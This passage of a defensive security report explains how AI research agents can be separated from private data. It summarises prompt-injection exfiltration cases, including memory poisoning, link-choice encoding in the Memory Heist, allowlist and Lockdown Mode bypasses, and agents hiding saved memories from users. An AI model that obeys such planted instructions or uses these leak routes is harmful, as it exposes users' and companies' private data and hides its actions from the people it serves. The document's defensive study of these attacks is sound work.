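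*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested how much separation can reduce agents' performance. The agents had to fix software bugs using reports that an outsider could have written. The researchers inserted instructions into the reports telling the agents to write a secret code to a file or delete a file. With GPT-5.2, a single agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs but carried out the attacker's instruction in 97.0% of the 232 tasks.

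The researchers then had one agent read the bug report and another change the software, with no communication from the first to the second. Both the attack success rate and the share of bugs fixed fell to 0.0%, because the agent that could change the software received no information from the report. When the reading agent could send a hint of up to 100 characters at each step, the system fixed 62.5% of the bugs and none of the original attacks succeeded.

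Hu and colleagues also wrote attacks specifically for this design, to make the reading agent pass on the attacker's text as its hint. Of 232 attempts, 11 (4.7%) succeeded even though a detector screened the hints. Longer hints tended to help the agent with its task but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

This suggests that a staged workflow needs the hand-off but is also vulnerable there. A research report is much longer than 100 characters, so it gives an attacker far more room for malicious instructions. However, the attacks in this experiment aimed to change files, which the agent needed to be able to do. To steal data from a private stage, an attacker would also need a way to send it out.

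Staging would also prevent the leaks that Gurung and colleagues measured in MosaicLeaks, which occur without an attacker, as long as the task text contained no private facts. But the agent would fail many of the questions that combine web and private sources. Removing web search should not lower its accuracy on question chains that use only private documents.

### Separating web and work data in existing products

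Users of a finished product cannot choose the tools for each call as a developer can, but some products have settings that help. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode turns a chat into something close to a private stage. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it limits browsing to cached pages, turns off deep research and agent mode, and prevents ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web. The software enforces these limits regardless of the model's output. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* adds that no live browsing requests leave OpenAI's network.

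Lockdown Mode protects data in the same way as the private stage. The agent may still read malicious instructions, but it has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI warns that planted text could still appear in a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. It also does not guarantee that the mode prevents theft, since connected apps and newly discovered techniques could still allow it.

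A user could create a staged workflow by hand with two chats. In the first, the user would run deep research on the public web, with no private apps or files. The user would then copy the report into a new chat with Lockdown Mode on and upload the private documents there. The second chat could not use deep research, so this works best when the private material is small enough to handle without it.

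Lockdown Mode doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works, so a private fact saved from a locked chat could enter a later chat with live web access. To prevent this, the user would need to turn memory off or use separate accounts for the two stages.

In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off connected apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against giving Lockdown Mode users even read-only access to untrusted apps. This advice addresses the gap that Rehberger's test exposed. OpenAI also advises against letting even trusted apps write data if an attacker might be able to see the result.

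Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Notion can turn off web search, which makes the assistant more suitable for private work, provided it has no other way to send data out. Employees then need a different tool for public research, and that tool should have no access to company data.

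## What can still go wrong after the stages are separated?

Staging protects private data only if the web stage has no access to private information and the private stage cannot send data to outsiders. A shared memory, a link in the final report or a tool left enabled by mistake can break these conditions, even in a system that looks correctly staged. Staging also doesn't make the web research accurate, so the private stage can build on false information.

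### Planted text in the hand-off

The hand-off carries text from the open web into the stage that reads private records. Suppose an attacker publishes a page falsely claiming that Acme Corp has just raised a large round of funding. The web stage reports this with a citation, and the private stage moves Acme Corp to the top of a salesperson's list of leads. The salesperson then spends the week on the wrong company, even though no data has leaked.

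A false detail in the report can also lead its reader to leak private data. The security company Forcepoint found that a poisoned page can plant a fake vendor or support contact in an agent's memory, and that the agent may present it as fact months later, according to ITPro. A hand-off could carry the same false contact. An employee who trusts the report might then email private details to the attacker, and no restriction on the agent's tools would prevent that.

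Summarising web pages does not reliably remove planted text. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a simulated email assistant that remembered earlier conversations. In one version, a second model reduced each conversation to short facts before saving them, much as a web stage condenses pages into a report. The attack still succeeded in 80% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini. The researchers had tuned the attack text to this setup, so a page written without knowledge of the setup would probably succeed less often.

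Developers can make the hand-off safer in three ways, and each misses something.

The web stage can fill in fixed fields instead of writing prose, such as a four-digit founding year, a country from a list and a valuation as a number. Ordinary software then rejects anything that doesn't fit. This check keeps instructions out of the year field but can still let through a wrong year. Most research also needs at least one free-text field, where an attacker can still place instructions.

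Limiting the length of free text does not reliably stop attacks. Piet and colleagues cut each saved memory to 80 characters, less than a fifth of the average length of the successful attack emails they sampled. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 20% when a second model wrote the memories. It stayed at 85% when the assistant kept its own list, because attackers could adapt their text to the limit.

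**Quotations marked as data.** The software wraps each passage from the web in markers, adds its source so that a reader can trace each claim, and tells the private stage that nothing inside the markers is an instruction. But the model may still follow instructions inside the markers. In the gardening experiment by Ye and colleagues, a model's internal classification of text depended more on the text's style than on its label. Piet and colleagues count such markers among the defences that adaptive attackers continue to break. The hand-off can also pass on a false claim by quoting it accurately.

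Staging makes human review practical, because a person can read one document before the private stage starts instead of hundreds of web pages. If the software shows that document as plain text, instructions hidden in white-on-white text become visible. A reviewer may notice a strange web address or a command addressed to an AI, but won't notice a plausible false valuation without looking it up.

Reviewers also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent emails that made personal agents save false memories without telling the user. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the memory, the user saw no sign of it, and it changed the agent's later behaviour. When the user's request also asked the agent to list its actions, the success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% for GPT-5.4 in the personal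 agent OpenClaw, but only from 71.4% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking for this list helps, but a log written by the surrounding software is better evidence. An automatic filter in the same study missed 91.6% of the malicious emails.

### Links and images in the final report

The program that displays the private stage's report may connect to outside servers even if the agent can't. Text planted in the hand-off, or in an email in the private data, could make the agent put part of a customer record into a web address in the report. A reader who clicks that link sends the data to the site. If the address is for an image that loads automatically, the program sends the data as soon as it displays the report.

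In its deep research guide, OpenAI advises developers to screen the links in an agent's results, including links to images, before opening them or passing them to users.

In messaging apps, ordinary links can also leak data without a click. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* (2026) explains that apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a page's title and thumbnail to preview any link in a message. To do this, the app sends the same type of request as a click would. If an agent delivers its answer through such an app, private data in a link can reach the attacker as soon as the message arrives.

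PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was vulnerable in its default setup with Telegram. The log of PromptArmor's test site shows a link preview request containing a name and an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to a service). OpenClaw users can turn link previews off with one line in a configuration file. PromptArmor also wants messaging apps to let developers control previews for each chat or channel.

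The safest general fix is to have ordinary software delete all web addresses and images from the private stage's report, then display the rest as plain text. Plain-text display alone isn't enough, because Slack may recognise and preview an address if a colleague pastes the report there.

A research report still needs citations. The web stage's software can number its sources, the private stage can cite "source 4", and the software can add the list of addresses at the end. The software should fix that list before the private stage starts and always print all of it. Otherwise the agent could leak data through its choice of addresses, as ChatGPT did in Radware's ZombieAgent attack. If an attacker controlled 20 addresses on the list and the agent could include or omit each one, its choices could convey up to 20 bits, enough to encode any six-digit number. With a complete, fixed list, link previews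 would send the same requests whatever the private records contained.

### Memory and chat history

The formal argument for staging assumes that the web stage starts with only its task and general instructions, but assistants with memory start with more. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, models an agent that retrieves text saved from earlier sessions before each new one. If one of those earlier sessions was a private stage, the next web stage may start with private facts in its context and use them in a search, even without an attacker.

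Chat history creates the same problem. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) reported that a malicious web page could make the assistant Grok send out a user's chats when the user asked it to summarize the page. A web stage that runs inside an old conversation therefore has access to private data, even with every connector off.

Memory can also carry planted text into later runs. In the attack by Piet and colleagues, a single email put instructions into the assistant's memory. They had no effect until the user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as health or tax. The assistant then emailed the user's message to the attacker. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of memory, even after 100 ordinary sessions in between.

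Saved text can influence a model more than the page or email it came from. Piet and colleagues explain that assistants typically put memories into the system prompt, the developer's top-level instructions, which models learn to trust. Defences that screen tool results do not check the text again after it is saved.

Attackers can also plant memories through web pages. *Hidden in Memory* tested attacks that plant false memories about the user through documents, web pages and code repositories. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of cases. Once a model had saved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw through email that the agent checked in the background. They succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases, using one email per case and no feedback from the victim's system. According to *From Untrusted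 Input to Trusted Memory*, agents that save and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

In a staged workflow, shared memory could allow a theft across three runs, each with the right tools:

1. A web stage reads a malicious page and saves its instructions to memory.
2. A private stage loads the instructions and, as they direct, saves customer data to memory.
3. A later web stage loads that data and sends it out in a web address.

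None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, but researchers have demonstrated similar steps separately. ZombieAgent, for example, made ChatGPT store sensitive information in its memory.

Piet and colleagues compared several safeguards. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 ordinary sessions. Each range covers the types of memory that the safeguard applied to. Each type had only 20 test cases, so a single case is 5%.

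| Safeguard | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 74–99% |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 59–89% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 75–89% |
| Save nothing after the assistant reads email | 0–5% | 54–71% |
| Label memories by origin and block sending after untrusted reading | 0% | 51–71% |

The two strongest safeguards made the email assistant much less useful. An assistant that saves nothing after reading email can't remember a contact's new address from a message. A staged research system loses less, because the hand-off already carries the web findings forward. The simplest choice is to start each run in a new conversation with memory and chat history off. If users need memory, the two stages should have separate memory stores.

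### When a setting leaves the route open

Atlassian's AI assistant Rovo works across the company's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which stores documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that starts when a user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise Jira tickets. Rovo gathers text from tickets and documents, adds it to a web address on the attacker's site and opens that address. A user who returns to the chat later sees suggested ticket updates and no sign of the leak.

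The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. PromptArmor found that this setting stopped searches but left Rovo with the tool that opens search results. That tool could also open addresses that Rovo had put together itself.

According to The Hacker News (2026), PromptArmor reported the problem on May 23, 2026, received a case number two days later, followed up in June and July, and published on August 5 after hearing nothing more. Nobody had independently reproduced the bypass, so The Hacker News attributes the finding to PromptArmor alone. It also could not confirm whether Atlassian had since fixed the problem. PromptArmor did not report any use of the attack against a real organisation.

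Atlassian did comment in SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, which covers a separate flaw called RovoBlast. The flaw let an attacker put instructions into Rovo's chat when a user clicked a crafted link. Atlassian fixed it on July 8. A spokesperson said the company was working with customers on protective controls and investing in further solutions. The spokesperson also said the attack requires a user to give Rovo untrusted content, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source.

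That advice is hard to follow for support tickets, which PromptArmor names as another way for planted text to reach Rovo. The statement also doesn't explain why the search setting left the page-opening tool available.

Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* describes two switches. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search the web. PromptArmor's finding concerns the search switch, so it does not show whether turning off web access would have stopped the leak. Atlassian warns that even turning off web access may not block a connected tool.

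Blocking Rovo for one Jira application may also do less than an administrator expects. According to Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise*, Rovo's shared search and chat features stay available as long as any other Jira application on the site still has Rovo on.

PromptArmor adds that Rovo loads images from addresses in its own answers, which could give data another way out, though PromptArmor did not demonstrate a theft by this method. It has reported such thefts in other products, including the log pages of OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI advises developers to review their logs, so log viewers should also display content as plain text.

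### Blocking the web outside the model

Web access should be blocked for the private stage in two places that the model cannot change. If the developer only tells the model not to use the web, the tool is still available, and instructions in planted text could override the developer's.

The first is the tool list, which should contain no tool for searching or opening pages. The Rovo case shows why the developer has to check the actual list instead of relying on the name of a setting. The second is the network, where the computer that runs the tools should block every connection except those to the model and the approved data sources, so that a tool left in by mistake still can't reach an attacker.

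Network rules work only on computers the company controls. In ShadowLeak, the request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's firewall could not block it. A company that uses a hosted product depends on the vendor's controls, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, but it can test them. An administrator can ask the assistant to open an address on the company's own test server, then check the server's log for the request. The same test with web search off could have revealed the gap in Rovo's setting. A single refusal by the model, however, would not prove that the route was closed.

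### Remaining connectors and code tools

A private stage without web tools may still have connectors that reach outsiders. For *RovoBlast*, researchers at the security company Varonis asked Rovo what it could read, and the answer included Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases, uploaded files and web pages. Any connector that can also write can leak private data if an outsider can see what it writes, for example in a shared document or a Slack channel with guests. Even a read-only connector sends its queries to whoever runs the server, as Rehberger's connector test showed.

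In RovoBlast, the data left through ResearchAgent, a tool built into Rovo that browses websites on its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* notes that the resulting log looked like ordinary research, so a reviewer could easily miss the theft. Varonis recommends disconnecting unused integrations and denying the assistant access to legal, HR and finance material. Starting a private stage with no connectors and adding only those needed to answer the question would be safer still.

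OpenAI also recommends checking the arguments of each tool call against a fixed format. A tool that fetches customer records could accept only "lead/" followed by a number, which leaves no room for a customer's details. This works less well for a search tool, which needs free text, so the developer has to trust whoever operates the search server.

Any code tool in the private stage also has to run without an internet connection. Otherwise a program could send a web request even without an attack, for instance when it tries to download a missing software package.

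### The follow-up search

A user who has read the final report may turn web search back on in the same conversation, for example to ask what Acme Corp's competitors charge. That undoes the separation, and any planted text that survived the hand-off is still in the context. The request looks normal, so a warning in the user guide is unlikely to prevent it.

The software can keep the stages separate by never offering a web tool in a conversation that has contained private data. A follow-up question that needs the web then starts a new web stage with an empty context. The user should see the exact task before that stage starts, because the task may include private details from the report, such as the customer's budget.

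Reviewing logs can reveal mistakes, such as someone having given the private stage a web tool, but it cannot recover data that has already leaked. OpenAI's developer platform can keep requests and tool calls for 30 days, unless the organisation has chosen zero data retention.

### A checklist for a staged system

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The web stage starts with only a task free of private facts and general instructions | Read its full context before the first search |
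| The hand-off uses fixed fields where possible, marks quotations with their source, and passes a human review | Put a harmless instruction on a test page and see whether it reaches the private stage |
| The private stage has only approved tools, and none of them reaches an outsider | Compare the tool list in the log with the approved list |
| The network blocks all other connections, including those from code | Run a program that contacts a test server, and check the server's log |
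| The final report loads no images or previews and contains no links written by the private stage | Put a test address in a draft report and check the server's log |
| The stages share no memory or chat history | Give the private stage an invented word to remember, then ask the web stage for it |
| No conversation regains web access after it has contained private data | Ask a follow-up question that needs the web, and confirm that the software offers no web tool |

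## Can the routes out be closed while web and private data stay in one run?

Staging takes web search away from any run that has private data, so the agent can't use the web to follow up on a private record. Vendors of finished products often keep both in one run and instead restrict what the agent can send out. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the restrictions below, so they still apply when the model follows instructions in planted text.

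### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's check, Safe Url, covers the addresses that ChatGPT opens by itself. When an agent builds an address from private data, such as a customer's record, the address is usually new. An address already on the public web is therefore much less likely to contain a particular user's data.

OpenAI therefore runs a crawler that collects addresses from public pages, as a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT opens a page or loads an image automatically only if that exact address is in the crawler's index. Otherwise, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation and lets them decide whether to open it.

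This should stop an attack like ShadowLeak, in which the agent added an employee's details to a web address on the attacker's server. Encoding the details can get them past a filter that looks for names, but it would not help the attacker here, because the encoded address would not be in the index either.

OpenAI aims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address of something it fetches. It does not promise that a page is accurate or free of harmful instructions, or that the site won't try to manipulate the user. A user who clicks through the warning can still send the data. Safe Url also does nothing about mosaic leakage, because it checks addresses and not search queries.

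Johann Rehberger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December, but he found ways around it, and the Mac and iPhone apps at one point lacked it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the newer check a significant improvement but describes a remaining leak, which OpenAI also acknowledges. An attacker can still have the agent spell out data through ready-made addresses, as in ZombieAgent, if all of those addresses are in the index. This takes 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and any larger blog probably has that many already.

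Rehberger points out that an attacker could also use thousands of addresses. With 10,000 of them, a single request could reveal a four-digit PIN.

Rehberger also suggests that the software keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either limit would make it harder to spell out a name with a repeated letter, but some leakage would remain. If the agent opens each of 36 pages at most once, the set of pages it opened can convey up to 36 bits, and a ten-digit phone number needs only about 33. But the model would have to apply a complicated code correctly, so a real attack would probably get less.

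A more ordinary risk is that an OpenAI team builds a new feature without knowing the check exists. Rehberger has often seen this happen with good security measures elsewhere.

### The Memory Heist

Anthropic instead bars its page-fetching tool from opening an address that Claude has composed. Until mid-2026, the Claude app allowed an address only if it appeared in the user's message, in search results, or as a link on a page that Claude had already fetched. An instruction to add private data to an attacker's address therefore failed, even if Claude tried to follow it.

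Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, showed that permission to follow links was enough to steal private data from Claude's memory. The app adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to every chat, and Claude can also search the full chat history. The attack needed no connector or special setting.

Paul set up a website whose first page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. The link for A led to a page with 27 more links, whose addresses all began with A, and so on. Paul asked Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. The server then logged ten requests, each for an address a character longer than the last, ending with "ayush-paul".

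As in ZombieAgent, the information was in the choice of links:

log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits per choice

Ten choices can carry at most 47.5 bits. Without the rule, an address with 200 freely chosen letters and digits could carry over 1,000 bits in one request. The rule therefore slows the leak by a factor of about 200, but a research run that opens 300 pages could in principle still leak 300 characters.

Paul's version needed less preparation than Radware's, which required a separate set of addresses for each position in the string. Paul's server created the next 27 links whenever Claude opened a page. Each address included all the earlier letters, so the last request revealed the whole name.

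Safe Url would probably have blocked this version after a few letters. There are about 206 trillion possible ten-character strings of letters and hyphens, and a crawler could not have recorded an address for each one. The attacker would have had to use a fixed set of indexed pages instead.

Until then, the user had asked for the name, and Paul still had to make Claude leak it during an ordinary request. Simple planted instructions were unreliable, so Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a fake security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects many real websites. The fake check contained instructions for AI assistants to identify their user by following the links. The server sent this text only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude's, so a person inspecting the site would not have seen it.

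Claude leaked Paul's name, employer and home town. Paul notes that the leak included answers to security questions, and nothing in the chat showed that it had happened.

Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links inside pages it has fetched. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix also makes research harder. For example, Claude can't follow a link from a company's home page to its list of products unless a search also returns the list or the user supplies its address.

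Search results are still an allowed source, so an attacker with many pages in them could offer Claude a choice among those pages. But the search provider selects and ranks the results, so the attacker has much less control than with a page of 27 links.

### The fetch rule for developers

Developers who build their own research agents on Claude do not automatically get the same fix. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its developer guide, the tool still accepts addresses from earlier fetch results by default. Developers can turn off each permitted source of addresses separately, and would have to turn off fetch results to match the app's current rule.

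By default, the fetch tool also accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools, even if those results repeat text that Claude wrote. If the agent can run code, Claude could write a program that prints an address containing a customer record, and the fetch tool would then accept that address. Anthropic describes this problem and shows how to exclude a tool that runs code.

User messages can also contain an attacker's address. Willison pointed out in September 2025 that many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into the message they send on the user's behalf. The tool then treats the attacker's address as one the user supplied.

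The tool also blocks addresses that seem to contain a password or an API key, unless the developer or user supplied that secret. This protects credentials but not a customer's name or budget.

For developers worried about data theft, Anthropic suggests turning the fetch tool off, capping the number of fetches or restricting the tool to sites known to be safe. A cap of five fetches limits the leak to about 24 bits if each page has 27 links, or about 50 bits if each page has 1,000. A tight cap would prevent most deep research, which depends on opening many pages.

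### Lists of permitted sites

Restricting the agent to a list of permitted sites should stop it from contacting an attacker's server directly, but attackers have often found a permitted site that would pass the data on to them.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a few sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release in January 2026, describes an attack that used this access. The user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file with hidden instructions. The instructions made Claude upload the largest available file to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's account key. The file, which included parts of Social Security numbers, went to a permitted site but ended up in the attacker's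 account. Cowork did not ask the user to approve anything.

A list of sites cannot prevent this, because it doesn't distinguish between accounts on the same site. Rehberger had described the same route out of Claude's code tool in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, months before the Cowork demonstration. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged that report but didn't fix the problem. After the demonstration, Anthropic began updating the virtual machine to restrict access to files, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

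Google's coding tool Antigravity had a more obvious hole. Its default list of allowed sites included webhook.site, where anybody can create an address and read the requests sent to it (Willison, 2026, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*). PromptArmor hid instructions on a web page that posed as a software integration guide, and the instructions made the agent collect login credentials from the user's files and open a webhook.site address with the credentials attached.

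The Salesforce case resembles OpenAI's sales-lead example. Researchers at Noma Security submitted instructions through a public enquiry form, and Salesforce's agent followed them when an employee asked it about the new lead. The agent put the email addresses of other leads into the URL of an image in its answer. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but the registration of one of them had expired. The researchers registered that domain and received the data. Salesforce then corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from generating links to untrusted sites.

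A site on the approved list can also forward a request elsewhere, and software that checks only the first site would approve the request. OpenAI gives this as one reason Safe Url checks exact addresses instead of sites. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a page on Anthropic's claude.com that forwarded visitors to any address without checking it.

Mistakes in the matching code can also defeat a list of trusted domains. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checked only whether a domain started with a trusted name, so an attacker could pass the check by registering a longer domain that began with that name. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

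The list also has to apply to every tool. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's network restrictions do not cover its web search and page-fetching tools.

A short list of allowed sites can still work for narrow research. An agent that answers tax questions might need only a few government sites, and a developer could check that none of them forwards requests or lets strangers receive data. The sales agent is harder to restrict because it may need any company's website. A longer list would help it but give the developer more sites to check. OpenAI also warns that strict lists cause frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

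### Searching a stored copy of the web

An agent can read web pages without contacting any website if a crawler with no access to the private data saves copies of the pages before the run. The agent's requests then go to the stored copies, so the sites' owners learn nothing from which pages it opens. With a stored copy, Claude could still have chosen letters from Paul's page in the Memory Heist, but Paul's server would not have received its choices.

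This works only if the software refuses to open pages that are missing from the copy. An ordinary cache fetches a missing page from the live site, so the site's owner can again see what the agent requested. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, caches pages to reduce repeat requests, but developers should not rely on this to prevent data theft.

Search queries still go to whoever runs the stored copy. If a company runs its own copy, no outsider sees the queries, so the agent can use private facts in its searches without leaking them. If the agent's vendor runs the copy, the vendor sees the queries but usually has the conversation already. If a separate search company runs it, mosaic leakage to that company continues.

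The main drawback of a stored copy is that it goes out of date. An agent could use it to learn what Acme Corp makes, but might miss a funding round announced yesterday or a price that changed this morning. The copy will also lack pages the crawler never found, which may be a serious gap for research on small suppliers. Using a stored copy also doesn't remove planted text. If the crawler saved a malicious page, the agent may keep reading it even after the site's owner has cleaned up the original.

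### Lockdown Mode in December 2026

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, described earlier as a way to run a private stage by hand, browses stored copies of web pages, so a user can combine uploaded documents with web pages in one chat. OpenAI warns that search results in this mode may be limited, unavailable or stale.

Lockdown Mode turns off deep research and agent mode, so it does not make deep research safe to use with private data. It also prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and stops users from approving network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and code. ChatGPT can still look up older web pages during a chat, but it can't research a question over hundreds of steps as an agent.

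Connected apps remain the main gap. On personal and self-managed small-business accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and changes to app data when either conflicts with its protections. In larger managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay on. OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk because the app can supply sensitive data even if data can't be sent out through it. Administrators can reduce outgoing requests by letting ChatGPT search a stored index of company documents instead of querying the app live.

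Lockdown Mode also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On personal and self-managed business accounts, users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and might well do so when a search returns only old pages.

Check Point, a security company, found a way to get data out of ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT could preview a web page written in a chat. The app ran the preview in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it from contacting outside sites without the user's consent. But code in the preview could create another frame inside the page and use it to open a pop-up window that the sandbox did not restrict.

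An attacker could deliver the code through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a malicious GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT), and use the window to steal chat messages. This required no click in the desktop app. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026, and Check Point published it in November.

The limits on browsing had worked, but the data left through a display feature they did not cover. Check Point Research had found a similar oversight in March, described in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). ChatGPT's environment for running code was supposed to have no internet access, but a hidden connection let a single malicious prompt leak messages and uploaded files.

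### How these controls compare with staging

The guarantees in the table hold only if each control works as designed. The row on Anthropic's fetch rule describes the Claude app after the fix.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Url | The agent does not automatically open an address missing from the public index | Choices among indexed addresses; search queries | Automatic access to pages outside the index |
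| Anthropic's fetch rule | Claude opens no address that it composed | Choices among search results; search queries | The ability to follow links from page to page |
| List of permitted sites | The first request goes only to a listed site | Forwarding; listed sites where outsiders can receive data | Most of the web |
| Stored copy of the web | No website receives a request during the run | Queries seen by the copy's operator; other tools | Recent pages and pages the crawler missed |
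| Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT's browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network | Connected apps; Codex; undiscovered flaws | Deep research, agent mode and recent pages |
| Staging | Web queries reveal no more about the private data than the task text does | False claims in the hand-off; any route out of the private stage | Web searches that depend on a private record |

Safe Url and the fetch rule preserve the most function. The agent can read a customer record and then search the web based on what it finds there, which a staged agent can't do. They also offer the narrowest protection. They limit how much an attacker can learn from each page request, but they don't stop the agent from putting private facts in its search queries, which can happen even without an attack.

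With staging, the developer doesn't need to find every way a web request could carry private data, because the run that makes web requests has no private data. The private stage is still secure only if its routes out are closed. Someone who had used Lockdown Mode for that stage before September 18 would have been exposed to Check Point's attack. But a private stage that developers build themselves needs no web access, so they can block all web traffic from it at the network level. A combined run needs some web traffic, so the software has to separate harmless requests from harmful ones.

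Searching a stored copy of web pages that the company hosts itself comes closest to closing the routes out while keeping web content and private data in one run. The agent can base its searches on a private record without any outsider seeing the queries. For questions that don't depend on recent news, this may be a better choice than staging, though someone must collect and maintain the copy.

### Are layered defences enough?

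OpenAI presents Safe Url as one of several layers of defence, alongside training against prompt injection, product controls, monitoring and continuous testing by its own red team. It says Lockdown Mode, which has the strictest controls, is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users". Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the loss of function is worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

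In June 2026, OpenAI went further on its help page, stating that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. OpenAI has since replaced that sentence, and the page now describes prompt injection as a known security risk when an AI system processes untrusted content.

There is a reasonable case for layering defences. If three defences each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Many users also have little in their chats that would interest a thief, and they would lose useful features every day to prevent a rare event.

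Willison rejects this reasoning for security. He says "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that work. He would instead remove one part of the lethal trifecta, usually the route out, because that is the easiest to remove. In *OpenAI Help*, a note on Lockdown Mode, Willison (2026) welcomes the mode because it relies on fixed rules instead of an AI system that an attacker could deceive. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI nearly concedes this when it says that some network features carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

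The disagreement partly depends on whether the layers fail independently. A plausible business pretext could deceive both the agent and a detector of planted text, especially if both are language models. The combined failure rate would then be much higher than 0.1%. An exact-address check doesn't share this weakness, because a persuasive story doesn't change whether an address is in an index.

OpenAI's advice for "most users" fits attacks aimed at particular people, since few users are worth the effort. But a malicious web page can reach every agent that opens it. The advice is of little use to a company that connects its customer database to an agent, because the company has much more to lose from such a page than someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals.

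Fixed rules have also failed, as the Memory Heist and Check Point's findings show, but they are easier to repair. After Anthropic removed the permission to follow links, no rewording of the planted text could restore it, whereas a model trained to resist an attack may still fail against a paraphrase of it. Nobody can measure how many overlooked routes remain.

By August 2026, Willison (2026) had less hope that barriers would contain a capable agent. He had seen how effectively frontier models found ways through firewalls when they trusted their instructions, and he wanted to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

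## What can be done when a question needs both sources at once?

A simple staged workflow can't answer a question whose web search depends on something in a private record. Nobody seems to have counted how often such questions come up in real office work. The evidence comes from benchmarks, whose makers chose how the public and private parts fit together.

### Questions that split and questions that don't

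Gurung and colleagues found that the business questions in *DRBench* (2025) mostly split cleanly into public and private parts, and the way the tasks were written helps explain this. The benchmark has 100 tasks in ten fields, such as sales and compliance. For each task, the DRBench researchers chose a public web page, wrote a question that the page could partly answer, and then invented private facts to supply the rest. In one example, grocers need a plan for tracing food, according to the page, and a private document could add what the plan would cost. Because the private facts were added last, the agent never needs one to find the page. DRBench shows that plausible business questions can split cleanly, but not how many do.

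In *Reasoning over Public and Private Data in Retrieval-Based Systems*, Arora, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured how much accuracy is lost by always searching public sources first. They collected questions that each require two documents. Each document was either a Wikipedia passage or an email from the energy company Enron, and the emails stood in for private data. Their system answered 45.0% of the questions exactly right when it could search freely. The score fell to 36.1% when the system could no longer use an email to search Wikipedia, and to 19.1% when it could search only the emails.

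The test was balanced between emails and Wikipedia at both steps, so presumably about a quarter of the questions led from an email to Wikipedia. Losing a fifth of the correct answers is roughly what one would expect from that mix. A current model would score higher overall, but it still couldn't look up a name it wasn't allowed to send out.

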